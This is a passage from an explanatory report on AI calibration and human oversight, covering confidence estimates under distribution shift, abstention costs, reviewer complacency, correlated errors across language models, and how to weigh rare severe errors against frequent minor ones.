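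On one set of pictures, temperature scaling reduced the ECE at the median distortion from 0.127 to 0.049. But for a quarter of the distortions, the ECE after scaling was still at least 0.18. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks lowered that threshold to 0.11 but took about ten times as much computation. On ad-click data that the researchers had partly scrambled, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to shifted data.

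Newer repairs have the same weakness. On six sets of unfamiliar questions, the model that Damani and colleagues trained with their reward had an average ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the ordinarily trained model. But this was still seven times its ECE on familiar questions. *CALIBER* (2026) reports further gains from training models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, but their ECE on unfamiliar questions was still above zero.

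Zhang and colleagues found a larger drop. When they fitted their formula to runs on a multiple-choice test and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, its percentages were much less accurate, with an ECE of 0.50 instead of 0.03. Its ranking was still as good, with an AUC just as high as when they fitted it to the exam itself. Fitting the formula to seven sets of questions helped, giving an ECE of 0.12 on an eighth set not used in the fitting.

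Sometimes the ranking fails too. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies software that lets a language model answer a medical question directly if its confidence is high, and otherwise gives it relevant documents first.

| Questions | Accuracy without documents | Change with documents | AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72% | +2.4 points | 0.78 |
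| Health and biology | 81% | −1.4 points | 0.89 |
| Specialist medicine | 15% | +11.2 points | 0.51 |

Confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones where documents made little difference, but it was useless for this where documents helped most. In the latter case, five corrections did not raise the AUC above 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. At least one of them could not have raised it, because AUC depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence, and that correction left the ranking unchanged.

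The model in this test dates from 2024, and its AUC is uncertain because it got only 74 of the 500 specialist questions right. But She and colleagues also asked five newer, much larger models to state their confidence. Qwen3.7-Plus had the highest AUC on the specialist questions, 0.61, compared with 0.87 on the licensing exam. The other four had AUCs between 0.41 and 0.54. Two of those, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, also had AUCs close to chance on the licensing exam, so harder questions do not explain the whole problem.

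She and her colleagues recommend giving the model documents for every question unless someone has tested its confidence on that kind of question. This is sensible when a search takes little time and money, but a hospital could not apply the same rule to consulting specialists.

### Errors that a model repeats

Repeated sampling relies on a model's errors varying between samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as one where the model's main answer is wrong and all 15 further samples match it in meaning. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.88 for detecting errors that varied between samples, but only 0.46 for self-consistent ones.

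That second result largely follows from the definition. If all the samples agree, the semantic entropy is zero, its lowest possible value, so no right answer can appear more certain and the AUC cannot exceed 0.5. How often such errors occur matters more. In Meyer and colleagues' test, all three extra samples repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* also cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed.

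Taking a majority vote can lower accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. A majority vote of 15 independent samples would be right only about 21% of the time. More samples give a better estimate of the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong.

Common misconceptions are a likely source of such errors, because models learn them from human writing. On a test built around misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* found that semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between a model's answers, had an AUC of only 0.58. Classifiers that read the model's internal activity scored between 0.77 and 0.92. A model can therefore contain information about its errors that does not show up as disagreement between its answers, but using that information requires access to the model's internal activity.

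Longer reasoning may not help. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. Checking whether repeated answers agree would therefore be a less reliable way to detect errors in the models people increasingly use for hard questions.

### Errors inside a calibrated average

Calibration does not remove errors, so the effect of a repair depends on the confidence threshold for accepting an answer. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 99% confidence and 900 are right. Relabelling all of them as 90% reduces the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.09 to 0. If software accepts answers above 95%, it will now send all 1,000 to a reviewer instead of none. If it accepts answers above 85%, all 100 errors will still get through.

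A low ECE can hide such uninformative confidence, so *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats ECE as secondary and relies mainly on the Brier score and a similar measure.

Even when an AI system's confidence helps distinguish correct claims from wrong ones, some errors still receive high confidence. When Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write 100 claims about people's lives, its average confidence was 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for claims that Wikipedia contradicted. Only five claims were contradicted, but one of them had a confidence of at least 90%, so a reader who checked only claims below that level would have missed it.

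### Calibration after an update

Developers fit a repair to one version of a model, and it may not suit the next. Suppose a company corrects an overconfident language model by applying a temperature of 2, and the provider then releases a new version that is already well calibrated. On a question with two options, the old correction turns an accurate 90% into 75%, and the software sends good answers to review. If the new version is instead more overconfident than the old one, the correction is too weak, and bad answers pass without review.

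Meyer and colleagues warn that updates to commercial models may change their calibration, but they did not measure how much. The risk is plausible because, as described earlier, newer models are sometimes worse calibrated than their predecessors.

A company can also cause such a change by editing its instructions to the model. Meyer and colleagues asked for confidence in the same answers using different wordings of the same question. Between 4% and 9% of the answers moved across an 80% threshold.

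Companies can guard against both problems by keeping a set of questions with known answers and running it after every change. The set has to be fairly large. With 400 questions and 90% accuracy, chance alone can move the measured accuracy by about 3 points in either direction, so the test would miss smaller changes. It would also miss a change that affects only the kinds of questions missing from the set.

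### The price of declining to answer

When a repair leaves some errors in place, a system can abstain, or decline to answer, if its confidence is low. Abstention reduces errors but also withholds answers that would have been right. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, with 400 answers at 99% confidence, 300 at 90%, 200 at 70% and 100 at 50%.

| Lowest confidence it will answer with | Answers given | Errors | Right answers withheld |
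|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 144 | 0 |
| 70% | 900 | 94 | 50 |
| 90% | 700 | 34 | 190 |
| 99% | 400 | 4 | 460 |

The first step withholds one right answer for every error it prevents. The last step withholds nine. In general, declining answers with calibrated confidence $q$ costs

$$\frac{q}{1-q}$$

right answers for each error avoided. At 99%, the price is 99 right answers. That may be worth paying for the dose of a drug, but rarely for a film recommendation.

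These trade-offs hold only if confidence ranks the answers well. If the AUC is 0.5, as it nearly was for the specialist medical questions, preventing half the errors means withholding half the right answers too. In the example, the model would withhold 428 right answers to avoid 72 errors. With the ranking in the table, it can avoid 110 errors by withholding only 190.

An unsuitable threshold can leave even more questions unanswered. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds meant to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. A Llama model answered 69.5% of science questions with a threshold fitted to the same kind of question, but only 28.8% with one from a harder, more general test. When a threshold fitted to one set of trivia questions was used on another, the system answered none. Laya's threshold had the opposite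 problem and let through more errors than planned. Refusing too many questions is usually safer than letting through too many errors, but a company that sees its system refuse most questions may be tempted to lower the threshold without testing it on the new kind of question.

Models are also poor at deciding for themselves when to abstain. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test on which language models struggled to decline questions appropriately and often did worse after further training in reasoning.

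## Do people check less as models become more reliable?

The errors that remain after these repairs do harm only if nobody catches them. If $r$ is a model's error rate and $m$ is the share of its errors that people miss, the rate of uncaught errors is

$$u = r \times m.$$

A more accurate model has a lower $r$, but it may also lead people to check less carefully, which raises $m$. Researchers call this complacency. For example, if a new model makes fewer than half as many errors as the old one, its reviewers may pay less attention because they seldom find anything wrong.

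| | Error rate | Share caught | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| New model | 2% | 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The rate of uncaught errors rises from 1.0% to 1.6%. In general, an improvement backfires when the share missed grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks:

$$\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{m_{\text{old}}} > \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}}.$$

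In this example, the share of errors that reviewers missed grew fourfold, from 20% to 80%, while the error rate fell by a factor of only 2.5. Fewer errors would have got through than before if the reviewers had still caught more than half of them. If the new model's error rate had been below 1%, this would have been true even with no checking. The danger is greatest with models that are good enough for people to relax but still need checking.

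The total number of errors also depends on the number of outputs. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI-assisted development triples the applications it receives, so harmful approvals rise by half.

### Why rare errors are hard to find

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which looked at industrial plants and aircraft. Automatic controls had taken over the routine work, and people were left to watch the controls and step in when something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that people do this badly. Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring a system properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, because people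 can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators also lose skills they do not use, yet an emergency demands more skill than ordinary work. Bainbridge noted that the operators of the time had learned by running plants by hand, and their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

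Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the later experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Complacent people may therefore be busy with other tasks rather than lazy.

Errors are harder to spot when they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people searching for something rare, such as an unusual type of blood cell, answer "no" more often and miss a larger share of the cases. Adding reviewers may not help much, because people who all see few positive cases tend to make the same mistakes.

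In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues found that the more work automation did, the better people performed while it functioned and the worse they performed when it failed. This harm was most likely when the automation selected an action rather than only analysing information. However, the experiments varied how much the automation did, not how often it was wrong, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of rarer errors. Their results were also inconsistent, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces.

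### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Dell'Acqua tested this more directly in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers.

Each recruiter received either no AI advice, advice that was about 75% or 85% accurate, or perfect advice. Those with advice knew roughly how accurate it was. Everyone assessed four applications alone and eight more under their assigned conditions, with feedback on each decision. They assessed the other 32 applications without feedback. The main results come from those 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

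| AI advice | Followed the advice | Time per application | Right decisions | Score including confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Perfect | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% | 7.84 |

(These are the averages without AI plus the estimated effects of each kind of advice.)

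Recruiters with the less accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate version, a clear difference. But those with the 85% version took about as long as recruiters without any AI. The worse advice seems to have made recruiters more careful, but there is little sign that the better advice made them less careful than usual.

The evidence on decision quality is much weaker. Recruiters with the less accurate AI were right one percentage point more often, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.5). They did better on the score that gives more credit for confident correct decisions, but the difference was only borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06). *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) also points out that the instructions differed in more than the percentage. For example, they said the better AI performed "very well" and the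 other "well", so the wording could have caused part of the effect.

Dell'Acqua does not report how many of the AI's errors the recruiters caught, but the table implies a rough answer. A recruiter is right after following good advice or rejecting bad advice. If $a$ is the AI's accuracy, $f$ the share of advice followed and $d$ the share of right decisions, then

$$\text{share of bad advice rejected} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{d - f}{2(1-a)}.$$

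By this calculation, recruiters caught about 52% of the bad advice from the 85% accurate AI and 95% of the bad advice from the 75% accurate AI. Uncaught bad advice would then make up about 7% of decisions with the better AI and 1% with the worse one, a backfire of the kind in the first example. But the recruiters with the worse AI also rejected about 31% of its good advice, compared with 22% for the better AI, and this cancelled out nearly all of the benefit of catching more bad advice.

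The 95% is suspiciously high. If recruiters had ignored the 75%-accurate AI, and their mistakes had been unrelated to its mistakes, they would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time. They agreed only 53% of the time. They may have distrusted it so much that they tended to go against its advice, or the measure of following advice may be less simple than it looks.

Collins has a more fundamental objection to keeping recruiters alert. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, while the recruiters who could overrule it were right only 74% of the time. For this task, a company would do better to remove the recruiters than to give them worse advice. Human checking is worthwhile only where people can recognise errors without rejecting too many good outputs.

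### Experiments since 2025

People do not always notice when reliability changes. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people classified abstract shapes, or judged whether pictures were real or fake, with the help of advice presented as coming from an AI. Partway through, the advice became much less accurate for a while. Participants reported more trust and less distrust after the decline, although the researchers had expected trust to fall. Participants instructed to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice performed worse than those given neutral instructions. A general warning may therefore be a poor remedy for complacency.

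In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI that drew diagrams and made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the AI less. This fits the idea that people rely more on more reliable systems, but the experiment measured how much people used the AI, not how many errors they caught. Complacency should also be most serious at error rates well below 10%, the lowest rate tested.

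*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. The study doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught more errors from a worse AI. But if reviewers already miss two thirds of errors, they would miss at most 1.5 times as many by checking less. A new model that made fewer than two thirds as many errors would therefore leave fewer uncaught, even if the doctors stopped checking.

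None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens after months of reliable service. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the whole field as mostly theory or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

### When checking less is sensible

Checking takes time, and it finds less when there are fewer errors to find. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how much a well-informed worker should check. If a draft contains an error, let $\kappa$ be the average number of minutes it takes to find. The share of errors missed after $V$ minutes of checking is then

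$$m = \exp(-V/\kappa).$$

Let $R$ be the time needed to repair an error that the worker finds and $L$ the time lost later if the error goes uncaught. Another minute of checking finds about $1/\kappa$ of the errors still uncaught, and finding one saves $L - R$ minutes. The extra minute is therefore worthwhile as long as

$$u \cdot \frac{L-R}{\kappa} > 1, \quad \text{that is, while} \quad u > \frac{\kappa}{L-R}.$$

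The right-hand side does not depend on the model's error rate. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, while an uncaught one loses the worker 600 minutes. The worker should stop checking once the rate of uncaught errors falls to 0.85%.

| Model's error rate | Best checking time | Share caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
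| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.50% |

A sensible worker checks less as the model improves, and until the model's error rate drops below 0.85%, the improvement saves time without reducing uncaught errors. (If the worker stops at the first error instead of reading the whole draft, a better model even lets slightly more through. Uncaught errors rise from 0.60% to 0.84% as the model's error rate falls from 30% to 2%.)

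By this standard, the reviewers in the first example cut back too far, since they should have gone on catching 58% of the new model's errors rather than 20%. But with the same costs, the new model is still an improvement. In minutes per draft:

| | Checking and repairs | Later cost of uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 80% caught | 8.4 | 6.0 | 14.4 |
| New model, 20% caught | 1.2 | 9.6 | 10.8 |

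A rise in uncaught errors is therefore not enough to show that people are checking too little.

### When it is not

The result changes if errors are more serious. The new model saves 7.3 minutes of work per draft but lets through six more errors per 1,000 drafts. It therefore saves time overall only if each uncaught error leads to less than 7.3 / 0.006 minutes, or about 20 hours, of lost time. If each leads to 100 hours, the new model raises the total time, including time lost to errors, from 68 minutes per draft to 97. If an error kills someone, the time saved hardly matters.

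The calculation also assumes that the person who saves the time is the one harmed by the errors. In the table above, the reviewer's work falls by 86% while the harm to whoever uses the draft rises by 60%. If the reviewer and the user are different people, the reviewer has no selfish reason to check. In Robert Dillon's case, the investigator failed to check the match, and Dillon spent the night in jail.

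An employer can try to pay reviewers to be careful, but this becomes harder as models improve. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research on this problem by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Suppose an employer can see only whether the final output is right, and pays a bonus when it is. A thorough check that catches every error raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by the model's error rate. If the check takes effort the reviewer values at $5, the bonus must be at least $5 divided by that rate, which is $100 at an error rate of 5% and $1,000 at 0.5%. The employer would have to pay it on nearly every output, including all those that were right without checking.

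Finally, reviewers need to know how often the model is wrong, but the number of errors they find is misleading. In the first example, they found 40 errors per 1,000 outputs from the old model and 4 from the new one. The new model therefore seems ten times as reliable, when it is only 2.5 times as reliable. Reviewers who conclude that its error rate is 0.4% will, by Lijo's rule, stop checking altogether. Uncaught errors then rise to 2% of outputs, and the reviewers find nothing that would correct their belief.

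Lijo tested the effect of such a mistaken belief on an AI reviewer rather than on people. The reviewer checked short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Since this was a single model with explicit instructions about costs, the result is weak evidence about human reviewers, but it is relevant to systems in which one model checks another.

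An employer can correct reviewers' beliefs by having someone else check a random sample thoroughly. It can also plant known errors and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* points out that organisations can change how often reviewers encounter rare cases without changing how common they are in real work. Bainbridge warned that operators will not trust a system that someone has deliberately made less reliable, so the employer needs to tell reviewers which errors were planted.

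### What happens to skill

Lijo's rule also shows why loss of practice matters. If reviewers get worse at finding errors, $\kappa$ rises. Suppose they need an average of 10 minutes to find an error instead of 5. It then makes sense to stop checking when the level of uncaught errors falls to 1.7%, double the previous threshold. With a model that is wrong 2% of the time, reviewers should check for less than two minutes and will catch only 15% of errors. They then get even less practice, so their skill may decline further.

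Checking less may not matter much while the model or an automatic checker catches nearly everything. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) examines what happens when such a checker stops working for a time. In the paper's model, as the checker becomes more precise, extra human skill usually prevents fewer errors while the checker is running. An organisation that judges skill by its everyday benefit could therefore let it lapse and discover the loss only during a breakdown. The number of reviewers does not show whether they have kept their skill, and retraining them once the checker has failed is too late because skill takes time to build.

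Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. An invoice reviewer could similarly read some invoices without seeing the model's total. This practice takes time, so it makes most sense where a breakdown would do serious damage and people would have to take over quickly.

People may also become worse at judging their own work. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, participants made diagnostic decisions either unaided or with different kinds of AI help. Confidence matched accuracy most closely among those who worked unaided. Those who handed over the judgement became overconfident, while those who had help with both memory and judgement became underconfident, so the effect depends on what the AI takes over.

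### Does confidence direct attention or remove it?

Accurate confidence estimates could reduce complacency by helping people decide which answers to check. But checking the doubtful answers leaves less time to check the confident ones, some of which are also wrong.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who skims them all catches 40% of the errors, or 8, and misses the other 12. If the model marks 200 answers as doubtful, she can skip the other 800 and read those 200 carefully, catching 80% of the errors among them. She then catches more errors than she would by skimming only if more than 10 of the 20 are among the marked answers.

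| Errors among the 200 doubtful answers | Errors among the 800 confident answers | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.8 |

The model's confidence helps if more than half of the errors are among the doubtful answers. In the last row, confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the reviewer would do better to ignore it and skim everything. Confidence was nearly as uninformative for the specialist medical questions described earlier.

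When confidence works well, it may also counter the prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss rare errors even when they look for them. In the first row, 8% of the doubtful answers are wrong, so the reviewer finds errors often enough to stay alert. Someone reviewing the confident answers would tend to miss the errors, because only 0.5% of those answers are wrong.

How software presents an AI's answers could also affect how well people check them. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for checking an AI's answers, including the source document, selected passages from it, and an explanation written by a language model. The explanation also recommended a decision, and people who saw it missed more of the AI's errors. A "high confidence" label could have a similar effect if people read it as a recommendation to accept the answer, although the study did not test such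 labels.

A clearer display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that showed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

If reviewers skip the confident answers, they will not notice when those answers become less reliable, for example after an update. Fully checking a random sample of them would reveal the change, but the sample has to be large because the threshold is strict. In Lijo's example, a reviewer has to find no errors in 352 drafts in a row to show that checking is unnecessary. A reviewer who samples 50 confident answers a week would need about seven weeks to check that many, and would have to start again after each update.

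## How should better reliability be weighed against the failures that remain?

A company choosing between two AI systems should compare the harm each one does in use, because harm can rise even when the number of errors falls. Suppose the company counts the errors that get past its reviewers in 10,000 uses of each system.

| | Minor errors | Severe errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 300 | 1 | 301 |
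| New system | 100 | 3 | 103 |

The new system lets through about a third as many errors. If a minor error costs 1 and a severe one costs $C$, the total harm is $300 + C$ with the old system and $100 + 3C$ with the new one. The new system is worse when

$$100 + 3C > 300 + C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad C > 100.$$

If a severe error does 10 times as much harm as a minor one, switching reduces the total harm from 310 to 130. If it does 1,000 times as much, switching raises the total from 1,300 to 3,100. The break-even point is 100 times, which can be surprisingly low in practice. If a minor error is a typo that takes a minute to correct, an error that wastes two hours of somebody's time is severe enough to make the new system worse.

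### Harm after people have adjusted

The same comparison works for any number of kinds of error. Let $N$ be the number of uses, $e_k$ the rate at which the system makes errors of kind $k$, $m_k$ the share of them that nobody catches, and $c_k$ the cost of each uncaught error. If checking and repairs cost $K$, the total harm is

$$H = K + N\sum_k e_k\, m_k\, c_k .$$

A test of the model alone measures only its error rates, $e_k$, but people may also check less carefully once they get used to a better system. Suppose both systems in the example make five severe errors per 10,000 uses, and reviewers catch four of the old system's but only two of the new one's. Then one severe error would get through with the old system and three with the new one. In tests of the models alone, the new one would still do better on minor errors and no worse on severe ones. To discover the problem, the company would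 need a trial with its own reviewers that lasted long enough for their habits to change.

Even then, a trial could easily miss the difference in severe errors. If errors are independent and each system handles 10,000 uses, the new system has about a 22% chance of making as few severe errors as the old one, or fewer, although its true rate is three times as high. The drop from 300 minor errors to 100 will be unmistakable, so the trial gives better evidence about minor errors than about severe ones, which matter more.

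Developers can look for rare errors instead of waiting for them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) recommends testing systems on unusual and extreme cases, including simulated ones. For example, the paper notes that a self-driving car may meet a stop sign that is tilted, partly hidden, or held upside down by a traffic officer who wants drivers to ignore it. It argues that companies have reasons to make systems fairly robust, but little incentive to prepare them for events outside past experience. Such tests can reveal that a severe error is possible, but the company still has to estimate how often it will happen in ordinary use.

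The company also needs to know what people would do without the new system. If better reliability doubles the number of uses, the extra 10,000 uses add another $100 + 3C$ of harm. But those users would otherwise have guessed, searched the web or asked a professional, and each of those options has its own error rate. A medical chatbot may do less harm than guessing but more than asking a nurse.

### Errors that people can undo, and errors that others pay for

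An error does less harm if somebody notices it in time to undo it. Suppose the harm is 5 units if somebody does and 100 if nobody does.

| | Errors | Share undone | Average cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 90% | 14.5 | 1,450 |
| New system | 50 | 50% | 52.5 | 2,625 |

A new system could make half as many errors as the old one and still do more harm if its errors are harder to spot. They may be harder to spot if the system writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

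Some harm is permanent even when an institution admits its mistake. A court could order Adelphi University to clear Orion Newby's record, but nobody could undo Robert Dillon's night in jail or the month of work he missed.

A total can also hide a shift of harm from one group to another. In the first example, suppose a severe error counts as 50, the company's staff deal with the minor errors, and its customers suffer the severe ones.

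| | Harm to staff | Harm to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| New system | 100 | 150 | 250 |

Switching reduces the total by 100 but leaves customers worse off. The company could compensate them in full and still be better off. If it doesn't, the choice is partly moral, and anyone who weighs harm to customers more than twice as heavily as harm to staff should prefer the old system. A company that reports only the total hides this choice from the customers who lose by it.

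### When many people meet the same error

Multiplying the number of errors by a fixed amount of harm assumes that each error is equally harmful however many others happen that day. Suppose 1,000 offices use AI to process applications, and each has a 1% chance of a serious fault on any day. If their systems are unrelated, about 10 offices will have a fault on a typical day, and there will almost never be a day when more than 50 do. If they all share one system that fails everywhere at once, all 1,000 will have a fault on one day in 100, on average, and none will on the other days.

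The average is 10 faults a day in both cases. But if technicians can repair 50 offices a day, they easily keep up with the unrelated faults, while the shared fault leaves 950 offices waiting at the end of the first day. (A shared fault has one advantage, which is that people are likely to notice it quickly and a single correction may fix it for everyone.)

Institutions could spread the risk by using models from different developers, but only if those models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

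Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. As models improve, they make fewer errors but may share more of the errors that remain.

Shared errors also distort comparisons between an old system and a new one, because companies often use a third model to judge both. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model it grades, it marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A company that has an old model grade its replacement could therefore underestimate the improvement.

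*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how alarming the agreement looks depends on how often one would expect independent models to agree. If a question has one tempting wrong option, even models with nothing in common will tend to choose it. The random rate of 33% is therefore too low a baseline for independence, although it is hard to say what the right baseline would be.

The choice of standard matters even more for a study of forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. The models' errors, calculated as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), had an average correlation of 0.77. He concluded that consulting all three models was only slightly more informative than consulting one.

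However, the outcome is part of both errors, which makes them correlated even if the forecasts are not. Suppose half of the events happen, and two people pick every forecast at random between 0% and 100%. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each random forecast a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = 0.75.$$

Spiro's figure is weak evidence that the three models share mistakes, because two people who know nothing and never communicate would get nearly the same result. He compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but it is unclear whether those were calculated the same way.

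Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting site. After ChatGPT's launch, the site's forecasts moved towards the models' answers no more than expected from people learning the facts. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

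### Rejection by every employer

Hiring is a case in which shared errors could hurt the same person repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that use language models to rank real résumés for the same job, with each firm interviewing the top quarter. If the firms ranked applicants at random and independently, the share of applicants with no interview at all would be

$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.3\%.$$

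If all 20 firms used the same ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% got none. Using a variety of models therefore helped a great deal, but still left far more people shut out than independent choices would have.

Random choice is an odd ideal, though, because firms that judge applicants well should often reject the same unsuitable people. Part of the 20% may therefore reflect good judgement. The harm is to suitable applicants whom every firm rejects for the same mistaken reason, and the simulated exclusion rate doesn't separate them from the rest. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument by Peng and Garg that shared rankings can benefit applicants on average. About as many people get jobs, and those who receive offers tend to receive several and can choose the one they like best, but this doesn't help the people who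 are shut out.

No single firm has to consider these effects when it chooses a system. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each institution but can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Twenty firms could each make the comparison above correctly, choose the same new system, and together do more harm than before. Only someone who looks across all the firms, such as a regulator, can detect that harm.

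### Should calibration be a main target?

Accurate confidence reduces harm by helping people and software catch more of a system's errors. Hu and colleagues argue that developers should therefore treat calibration as a primary target when they train and evaluate models. They want every benchmark to report it alongside accuracy, and they define it broadly enough to cover four failures:

- A model that should pick random numbers picks 7 far too often.
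- It states falsehoods with high confidence.
- It gives a narrow, stereotyped range of stories or opinions when many others would be equally valid.
- It misjudges its own ability, and so searches for facts it knows or fails to search for those it doesn't.

In each case, they argue, the model's probabilities do not match the ones it should have.

One objection is that these problems have different causes and need different remedies. Developers can reduce false statements by giving a model documents to consult, and increase variety by making its choice of words more random. They could also train a separate model for each kind of work and have software send each request to the right one. Hu and colleagues reply that this software would need to judge which model was competent, which is itself a calibration problem. Some requests also involve more than one kind of work, such as one for a creative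 but factually accurate story about Marie Curie.

The reply shows that calibration matters in every part of such a system, but not that the four failures have a common cause. Hu and colleagues present their framework as a way to diagnose failures and do not claim that miscalibration is the only cause, yet they also argue that lasting progress requires fixing a shared root. Their narrower claim, that the framework helps diagnose failures, is much better supported.

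They also reject the view that calibration will improve by itself as models advance. Even if they are wrong, calibration is worth measuring because results are uneven across tasks.

Measuring calibration cannot replace comparing harms. The old and new systems in the first example are right 96.99% and 98.97% of the time. If each reported exactly that confidence for every answer, both would be perfectly calibrated, however much harm a severe error caused. A developer whose only target was calibration would have no reason to prioritize preventing overdoses over preventing spelling mistakes.

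### The case for some overconfidence

The third objection that Hu and colleagues discuss is that perfect calibration may be undesirable. Many users want the single best answer, stated directly, and find hedges evasive. The experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues gives this view some support, because when people followed good advice too rarely, exaggerated confidence improved their decisions.

Hu and colleagues reply that this argument confuses a model's internal confidence with what an interface displays. A product that shows one plain answer still needs accurate internal confidence to determine when to offer several options or send the question to a person. Their reply is persuasive because a designer can show, hide or exaggerate an accurate confidence estimate of 80%, but can't recover that estimate if the model gives only an inaccurate 99%.

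It remains to decide how often a chatbot should express doubt. The earlier rule for passing an answer to a second model works for warnings too. If a warning costs the reader $w$ in time and patience, an uncaught error costs $L$, and readers catch a share $g$ of errors because of a warning, the chatbot should hedge when the probability $q$ that its answer is right satisfies

$$q < 1 - \frac{w}{gL}.$$

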